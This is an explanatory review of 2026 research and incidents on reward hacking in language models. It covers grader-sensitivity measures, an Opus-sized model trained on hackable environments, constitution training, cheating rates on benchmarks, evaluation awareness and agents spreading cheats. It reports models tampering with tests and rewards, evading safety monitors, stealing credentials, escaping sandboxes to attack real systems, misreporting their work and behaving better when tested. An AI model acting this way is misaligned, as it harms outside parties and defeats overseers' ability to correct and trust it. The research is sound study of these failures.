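Behaviour on ordinary tasks gives only indirect evidence of whether a model pursues a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change what a model believes about its grader and measure how much its behaviour shifts accordingly.

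They use choices that have no right answer. In the programming language Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression, called a comprehension, or with a longer loop. The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of made-up documents. In one copy's documents the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. The other copy's documents say the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and neither prompt mentions anybody's preference. The grader gap is

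$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $f$ is the feature, here comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. $R$ is the share of answers that contain $f$, so the first term comes from the copy that thinks the grader wants comprehensions, and the second from the copy that thinks the grader wants loops. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 percent of its answers and the second in 20 percent, the gap is 70 points. A model that gives the grader's wishes no more weight than the users' would have a gap of about zero, and one that sides with the users would have a negative gap.

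The documents need to describe two parties who disagree. In early trials they described only one, and a model that learned the grader liked comprehensions could infer that users liked them too. It might then write comprehensions to please the users.

Redwood Research trained cheating versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 by rewarding them for passing coding tests. The models learned to pass by altering the test files. The table shows the grader gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks. The averages cover three opponents: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

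| Model | Opponent | Before training to cheat | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Average of three | 33 points | 86 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Users only | 29 points | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Average of three | 2 points | 15 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users only | 0 points | 7 points |

The documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned, and writing a comprehension is not a way of cheating, so a learned set of cheating tricks can't explain why GPT-OSS changed so much. Training it to alter test files had made it more responsive to the grader's preferences in general, at least in programming. Kimi changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had internalized the training less.

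This seems to conflict with what Yudelson and Ivanov concluded from training the same two starting models, but the two experiments differ in what the model has to do. The documents put the grader's preference directly into the model's memory, and acting on it takes no effort. In the maze task, the model had to find out how the scoring worked. A model could tend to follow the grader's preferences when they are supplied and still not search very hard for them, which would also fit the large gains that Yudelson and Ivanov saw wherever the scoring was obvious.

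The measure was not always accurate when Højmark and colleagues tested it on three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, each trained to please either the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It identified all three correctly on short Python tasks, but on the other three sets of tasks the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't pursue its score or that it didn't absorb the documents.

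The gap can also widen without deliberate training in cheating. The researchers tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool and then needs that tool to finish the job. An early snapshot broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The late snapshot could therefore look more honest than the early one or far less honest, depending on what it thought the grader wanted. This was a single training run of one family of models, so other runs might not show the same trend.

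### A large model trained on 80 hackable environments

The most serious behaviour came from a much larger model, which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic described in August 2026. They trained a model the size of Opus, the company's line of large models, on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew were open to cheating, and called the result Hacker-Opus. They wanted to approximate what a real training run might produce if the company had not worked hard to prevent and detect exploits.

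Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training and then went much further in simulated cybersecurity tests. To get an answer key, it broke out of the area it was supposed to stay in, stole credentials, and attacked internal systems and those of outside companies. In one simulation it attacked an outside company's systems even after describing them as real. In another, it went ahead with an attack after reading notes from an earlier agent that had considered a similar one and stopped for ethical reasons. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

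The model also misbehaved outside cybersecurity. It would tamper with its own reward, gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader seemed to call for it, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. Its written reasoning in these cases was strongly focused on satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. Qi's team found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. They describe it as a model that seeks reward within a single task and will do harm to get it.

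Hacker-Opus pursued scores without general malice, but this carried over to harmful actions far beyond what one would expect coding exploits to teach. Its behavior also differs from the toolkit that Yudelson and Ivanov described, because it kept going through long sequences of steps to reach its answer key. The lack of malice is only partly reassuring, because ordinary tests of a model's character would mostly have missed the problem, as one of the researchers pointed out. Much of the work people give AI agents also includes some measure of success that the agents can pursue.

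All the attacks took place in simulations, and the researchers chose the environments because they were easy to exploit. A normal training run would contain a smaller share of such environments, and the experiment doesn't show how small the share has to be before the effect disappears.

### Whether a trained character prevents it

Developers normally teach a model how to behave before they train it with reinforcement learning. Many give it a character, often set out in a written constitution, and hope that this character will hold when a later task rewards different behavior. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this on GPT-OSS 20B in *It's Just a Small Weapon*.

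Their constitution had five rules, including to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation. The model learned it from made-up documents, then example answers, and finally reinforcement learning in which another model rewarded answers that followed the rules. The researchers then trained it on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's hackable coding environments and compared it with a GPT-OSS 20B model that had not learned the constitution.

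One of the held-out tests was ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one part of it, the cheating rate of the model without the constitution rose from 3 to 38 percent. The models with the constitution learned to cheat there too. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution made no difference, perhaps because these were single questions in conversation, while the cheating took place in long coding tasks.

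The character persisted to some extent on tasks unlike the ones where cheating had been rewarded. On School of Reward Hacks, which consists mostly of short written answers, the models with the constitution still cheated about half as often as the one without. Extreme cases of emergent misalignment stayed near zero for all the models, as in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment.

A companion experiment shows that a model can retain its rules but break them by reasoning that they do not apply. The experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the model without a constitution gave seriously harmful answers to 82 percent of these requests, compared with 60 percent for the models with one, but by 120 steps there was little difference. In models with a constitution, 92 percent of the harmful answers came with reasoning that the rules did not apply,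 for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon", compared with only 34 percent in the model without one.

Character training limited how far the cheating spread but did not stop a model from learning whatever behaviour was rewarded. It may also have made some of the cheating harder to catch. On one set of coding tasks, AI monitors flagged fewer of the exploits by models with a constitution, apparently because those models cheated on tasks where exploits are harder to spot. Khursheed and colleagues used a single small model and ran the training only once for each version of the constitution, so a larger model with more thorough character training might resist cheating better.

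### Why the experiments disagree

Every experiment that rewarded cheating for long enough produced models that cheated on some new tasks. Their results differ on whether the models also developed worse behavior.

| Experiment | Starting model | Where cheating paid | Broader misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Pretrained Claude model | Anthropic's coding tasks, with exploits described beforehand | Strong and consistent |
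| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Contest problems with three exploits, described beforehand | Some, mostly in two tests |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | 103 problems with wrong tests, and hints | Clear rise |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 | Many varied coding tasks, with no description | Almost none |
| Qi and colleagues | Opus-sized Claude model | 80 of Anthropic's training environments | Severe, but only where it could earn reward |
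| Khursheed and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B | Some of Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks | Extreme cases near zero |

One difference is that in the three experiments that found broad misalignment even when no grader was in view, researchers had described the exploits to the models beforehand, in documents or prompts. This may lead a model to treat "cheating" as a single trait with a bad reputation, whereas a model that stumbles on exploits one by one may learn only that each one works. Text about cheating can change behaviour by itself. Hu, Wright and colleagues found, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, that documents discussing Claude's tendency to cheat, without showing how, could either increase or decrease a model's cheating. In the UK institute's experiment, documents raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. But documents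 can't be essential, since MacDiarmid's team and Jose and Stastny also saw broad misalignment when they used only hints in the prompt.

Variety in the training tasks could have two opposite effects. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model with one or two exploits that always work may come to see itself as a cheat, while a model that needs many different exploits only learns a set of methods. That would explain why they found no malice, though they admit that they thought of this explanation afterwards and that Anthropic's 2025 tasks were probably at least as varied. The framework of van der Weij and colleagues predicts that variety encourages score-pursuit, because reasoning about the grader works on every task. Hacker-Opus fits that prediction better than Yudelson and Ivanov's models do.

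The starting models also differ. EleutherAI gave Qwen and GPT-OSS the same examples, and the two developed very different habits. Llama 3.1 8B resisted cheating in the arithmetic game after training that made Qwen2.5-7B cheat almost constantly. OpenAI had already given the GPT-OSS models safety training, which may have weakened the link between cheating and bad character. A newer model's training data may also include many accounts of coding agents that cheat but are otherwise harmless, and the model might imitate them. People who discussed Yudelson and Ivanov's results suggested both explanations, and nobody has tested either.

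The amount of training is a better explanation for differences in score-pursuit than for differences in malice. Jose and Stastny's runs lasted only 24 steps of four problems each, and misalignment appeared with the cheating and then levelled off. If so little training can cause misalignment, Yudelson and Ivanov probably did not miss it just because they stopped too soon. Sensitivity to the grader increased over a long training run in o3. Persistence may also need a lot of training, or a more capable model, and Hacker-Opus had both.

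Most of these experiments changed several things at once, so they can't show which difference mattered most. Published results may also leave out failures. One researcher who commented on Yudelson and Ivanov's work said that several groups had privately tried to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding cheating, some of them before MacDiarmid's team succeeded, and did not publish because they saw no such effect. Such gaps would make the effect look more common than it is, just as leaving out foreign birds that died in their first winter would make successful introductions look more common.

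## What current AI models do in settings they were not trained on

The researchers who deliberately trained models to cheat knew which exploits they had rewarded, but outsiders rarely know this about the models companies release. Developers keep most of their training environments secret, so outsiders who call a task new to a released model are usually inferring this.

Whether a model was trained on a setting is easier to infer for some tests than for others. Gray Swan's researchers write their own tasks for the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests that began in December 2026, and keep the tasks private so that they stay out of training data. Cybench, a popular cybersecurity benchmark, consists of old competition puzzles with solutions published online, so a model may have seen both the puzzles and the answers in training. Developers occasionally disclose how training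 shaped a behavior. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote programs that handled only the cases in a test, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that Anthropic attributed this partly to reinforcement learning that had rewarded such programs.

A new task can also contain a familiar kind of loophole. Almost any programming task comes with tests that a model could rig, whatever the program is for. Most of the evidence on released models involves loopholes like this, so it is more relevant to whether models reuse known kinds of exploit than to whether they invent new ones.

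### Eight settings with something to exploit

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. One is the setting with the empty file, where a model can score well by inventing an answer. In another, a customer service agent has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, but it can protect its rating by not sending the link to angry customers. In a third, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In two coding settings, one of the tests accepts only a wrong answer, so a correct program can't pass them all.

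A model might leave out the rating link by accident with any customer, so the researchers subtract its omission rate with friendly customers from its rate with angry ones. If it left the link out for 30 percent of angry customers and 10 percent of friendly ones, its score would be 20 percent. They count a negative difference as zero, so chance can push a score slightly above zero but never below it.

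Every frontier model tested gamed its task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of these, so the ranking is now less useful than the factors that raised or lowered the rates.

Reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models gamed their tasks. In each of four pairs of open models, the version trained in step-by-step reasoning gamed its tasks more often than the version from before that training, by between 32 and 170 percent. Olmo 3 had the smallest increase, but its earlier version had already learned from answers written by two models that had been through such training. On average, the rate rose fourfold in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others.

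The training consisted largely of mathematics and coding problems, so this roughly fits the third view, which predicts that the habit will be strongest in tasks similar to the training and weaker in others. The habit did persist outside coding, however. Part of the rise also reflects ability, since the earlier versions got stuck more often before they could cheat.

Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models the researchers tested this way gamed their tasks more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced the gaming. The two Claude models gamed their tasks at least as often with no reasoning as at any other level of reasoning, so some exploits seem more like reflexes than plans. Letting the model give up on a task, or telling it not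 to use the flaw, reduced the gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

### A boat race in text

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* addresses the original question more directly, because its small games are very different from a language model's usual work. The games are text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments from 2017. A model sees a grid of symbols and a list of possible moves, with no explanation of the goal. Some of the games track both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted.

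One game is a boat race with much the same flaw as CoastRunners. The agent earns points for entering squares marked with arrows, which are meant to lead it around the track. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping on and off one arrow, even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking went around the track.

| Boat race | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
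| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

GPT-5-mini's loop is weak evidence of skill at finding loopholes, because it earned less than half as much observed reward as completing laps as intended. The CoastRunners program had found a route that earned more reward than racing, whereas GPT-5-mini stuck with the first behavior that earned any.

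It is also hard to call a behavior specification gaming when nobody has told the model the goal. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps closed a little over half of the gap between its hidden reward and the best model's, which suggests that not knowing the goal explained much of its failure but not all of it.

In another game, the agent loses points for taking a hazardous shortcut only when a supervisor is present. All four models tested took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, though they may not have understood the symbol for a supervisor. Whether models misbehave only when unsupervised became a more serious question with later models.

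### How much the instructions matter

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its runs on one set of research-engineering tasks but in under 1 percent on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that o3 may have cheated more on the first set because it could read all of the scoring code, which would have made loopholes easier to find.

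The best-known result from that year came from Palisade Research, another non-profit, which told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 tampered with the game in 88 percent of its runs and never won normally. An older model, o1-preview, tried to tamper in 36 percent of 123 runs.

The wording of a prompt can also change how a model plays chess. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated a recent version of the test on OpenAI's Astra, telling it that the game would measure "your ability" to play. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report. Since developers train these models to use tools, Hoang wondered what "your ability" excluded. When the prompt linked to a definition of "your own ability" as what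 the model could work out for itself, Astra did not use the engine in any of five games.

Five games is a small number. By the same reasoning that gave an upper limit for the citrate mutation, zero hits in five trials are compatible with a true rate as high as 45 percent:

$$(1-p)^5 = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.45$$

That is still far below 20 games out of 20, so the definition almost certainly made a difference. Astra did not mention the engine in its report, which is some evidence that it did not think the engine was allowed, since otherwise it would have had no reason to leave it out. But a model may also omit things from a report for no particular reason.

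In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested instructions on a larger scale, giving 22 models 23 puzzles from Cybench under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The agents had a web search tool, and the first prompt had no rule against looking up answers. Under this prompt, models passed 41.5 percent of the puzzles, but only 26.1 percent without what Kouremetis counted as cheating, so more than a third of the passes were suspect. Models cheated in 33 percent of runs when failed attempts are included.

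It is debatable whether a web search counts as cheating when nobody has forbidden it. The strictest prompt is more informative because it listed the banned actions and warned that using them meant automatic failure. Under this prompt, cheating fell to 8.5 percent of runs, so most of the original behaviour stopped when the rules became clear, and the rest broke explicit rules. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating under this prompt, and four models cheated more often after a warning than without one. The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the system that ran the test.

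Earlier checks found far less of this. The US standards agency NIST looked for cases where a model solved a Cybench puzzle with an answer from the internet, and found three for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for nine other models. Kouremetis also counted failed attempts, gave every agent search tools and tested newer models, so we can't infer a trend over time by comparing the two results.

A model told not to use one exploit may still use others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in ordinary command-line tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This lets researchers warn a model about some exploits and test whether it also avoids the ones they didn't mention.

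### Whether stronger models cheat more

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how models had behaved in its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any step outside those limits as cheating. None of the prompts encouraged cheating, but every model tried it at least sometimes. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the test software for the answer.

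The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from 475 runs of each model: 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. An AI monitor counted the cases, and AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat either more or less. The institute thinks the details of a model's training, including its training in good behaviour, shape the rate more than raw ability does. The figures fit this, though they could also hide a modest trend. With 475 runs and a rate near 12 percent, the standard error is

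$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{475}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points, so chance alone could account for the differences between the three OpenAI models.

Tests of older models suggested that more capable models cheat more. o3 was stronger than o1-preview and tampered with its chess games far more often, and reinforcement learning for reasoning made models both more capable and more inclined to game their tasks. Gray Swan's results from late 2026 look quite different. Its reward-hacking test gives each model 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, these cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 come from Gray Swan's own pages, and the others come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*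 (2026).

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The seven lowest scores among the 20 models all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable available, so ability alone evidently doesn't make a model cheat. If each scenario had only one variant, each model would have had 125 runs, and a single run would account for 0.8 percent. The order among the lowest scores therefore means little, but chance can't explain the gap between 1 percent and 60 percent.

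Gray Swan defines reward hacking broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary on the way to a goal. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This was as much careless or overeager work as a search for loopholes.

The choice of tasks also affects the rates. In Palisade's chess games, the sales quota and the coding problems with a wrong test, honest work can't succeed. Those tests measure what a model does when it must either cheat or fail, a situation users will sometimes create by accident. Gray Swan describes its tasks as ordinary, so its rates may be closer to what a user would see.

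Even if stronger models cheat no more often, AISI warns that they could find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. Asking models about their behavior can't replace monitoring it, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often showed no sign of it. In some cases, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

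### Less inclination, or better recognition of tests

A model can score well on a test of cheating because it is less inclined to cheat or because it recognises the test. A model can't have memorised Gray Swan's private tasks, but it may still recognise them as tests.

Telling a model that it is being tested may change how often it cheats. The best evidence is a small experiment from November 2026, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which used a task with a deliberately planted opportunity to cheat (a honeypot). Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added one sentence at the start of the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did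 the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

Anthropic's researchers also measure how often models recognise tests, using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to judge whether it treats a situation as a test and lets that affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The Mythos 5.2 figure applies at least roughly to Fable 5.2, because the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

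A rough calculation shows why that matters. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which a model takes its task for a test, $c_t$ its cheating rate in those runs and $c_u$ its rate in the rest. The overall rate is

$$c = a\,c_t + (1-a)\,c_u$$

Suppose peralice's sentence always convinced Fable 5.2 that it was being tested, so that $c_t$ is 7 percent. If the model never suspected a test without the sentence, $c_u$ is the observed 34 percent. But if it already suspected a test in 43 percent of runs without it, $c_u$ is 54 percent, almost as high as Fable 5.1's rate. In that case, nearly all of the apparent improvement between the two models would come from recognising tests. The 43 percent comes from different tasks, so this only illustrates how large the effect could be.

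The two models recognise tests at fairly similar rates (35 and 43 percent) but differ much more in how they respond when told about a test. If these measurements are right, the main change in the newer model is that recognising a test now affects whether it cheats.

A more charitable explanation for the drop is that the model infers from a sentence about measuring agent behaviour that the way it does the work counts, much as Astra learned from Hoang's definition what sort of ability was being tested. An employee who learns that a job is about good practice might also stop cutting corners, without intending to deceive anybody. The late snapshot of o3 was similarly sensitive, keeping or breaking its promises according to what it believed the grader wanted. If Fable 5.2's cheating were only a fixed habit, the extra sentence wouldn't have reduced it, so at least some of the cheating depends on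 the model's beliefs about the situation. The experiment can't settle whether those beliefs concern what the user wants or what a grader will punish. Either way, users don't normally start their requests by mentioning a benchmark, so the 34 percent figure is more relevant to them than the 7 percent.

peralice also looked for cheating where nobody had planted an opportunity. On a public programming benchmark, one task had a scoring flaw that its designers had not intended, and Fable 5.2 exploited it. The model had averaged about 10 percent on peralice's own set of honeypots, against about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, but peralice's impression was that it exploited weak graders and overstated its results about as much as Opus did. Some of the cheating was easy to overlook. In several runs, the model's description of its solution gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and at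 first peralice took the grader's complaints for false alarms.

Gray Swan's results partly agree with that impression, since Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same score there. Training models not to cheat on honeypots could make them honest, or it could make them good at spotting honeypots. Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped copying themselves whenever they received the inputs of his test, are a simple case of the second outcome. Low scores on tests are therefore good evidence of how a model behaves when a situation looks like a test, and weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Repeating peralice's comparison on the models at the top of Gray Swan's list would help, especially if it also included prompts that make the task look like real use.

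### Agents that learn from one another's cheating

These tests mostly run one agent alone, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. That could change how often agents exploit bugs, because an exploit that one copy of a model finds by luck may become available to all the others.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. Agents often copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

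The cheating then carried over to a different problem. Vaid gave agents a new task with an empty record, and 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. Nobody had adjusted the models' parameters in between, so the increase came from reading about one success.

In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A low cheating rate among agents working alone may therefore be weak evidence of how often agents would cheat in a large team with a shared record. The first-round rate of 33 percent depends on Vaid's instruction that passing the tests was enough, and a team with clearer instructions might cheat less at first.

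### Incidents that reached real systems

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* also reports that they were after a benchmark solution.

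One of AISI's cybersecurity tasks was impossible because of a mistake in the set-up. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

More disclosures followed in August. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one agent that faked identities to plant malicious software and another that broke into a real website. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a UK evaluation.

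These incidents all began as tests, and at least some of the tests instructed the agents to attack something. Similar break-ins would therefore be less likely from an agent doing an ordinary task such as booking a flight. But the systems the agents reached were real and not part of the tests. The test designers had assumed that a model would look for the answer inside the test, which is the kind of false assumption that Krakovna and colleagues call a failure of abstraction. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were still trying to get a good result on their task, but they went much further to get it than their designers expected. The model that Anthropic deliberately trained on hackable environments had behaved similarly, but only in simulations.

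A single incident disproves a claim that something never happens. It can also show what goal a model was pursuing, how far it went and which safeguards failed. But nobody outside the companies knows how many runs ended without trouble, so outsiders can't use an incident to estimate how often models do such things.

The website *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. Nobody has verified the reports. A language model sorted them, putting 217 under reward hacking and 45 under tampering with tests, compared with 1,566 under overeagerness. About 79 percent of all the reports involved either no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, and 121 involved severe harm.

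The 217 reports of reward hacking are not enough to estimate how often it occurred, because their number also depends on how many sessions people ran and how likely users were to notice and report a case. Suppose there were 100 million sessions. If users reported one case in ten, there would have been about 2,170 cases, or one in every 46,000 sessions. If they reported one in a thousand, there would have been 217,000 cases, or one in every 460 sessions.

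Comparing categories within the collection only partly avoids this problem. Reports of overeagerness outnumber reports of reward hacking seven to one, but a user is much more likely to notice a deleted folder than a test that passes for the wrong reason. A rise in reports over time could also come from more people using agents. Developers have the missing numbers because they record how many sessions their agents run. Checking a random sample of those sessions would give a rate that doesn't depend on what users notice.
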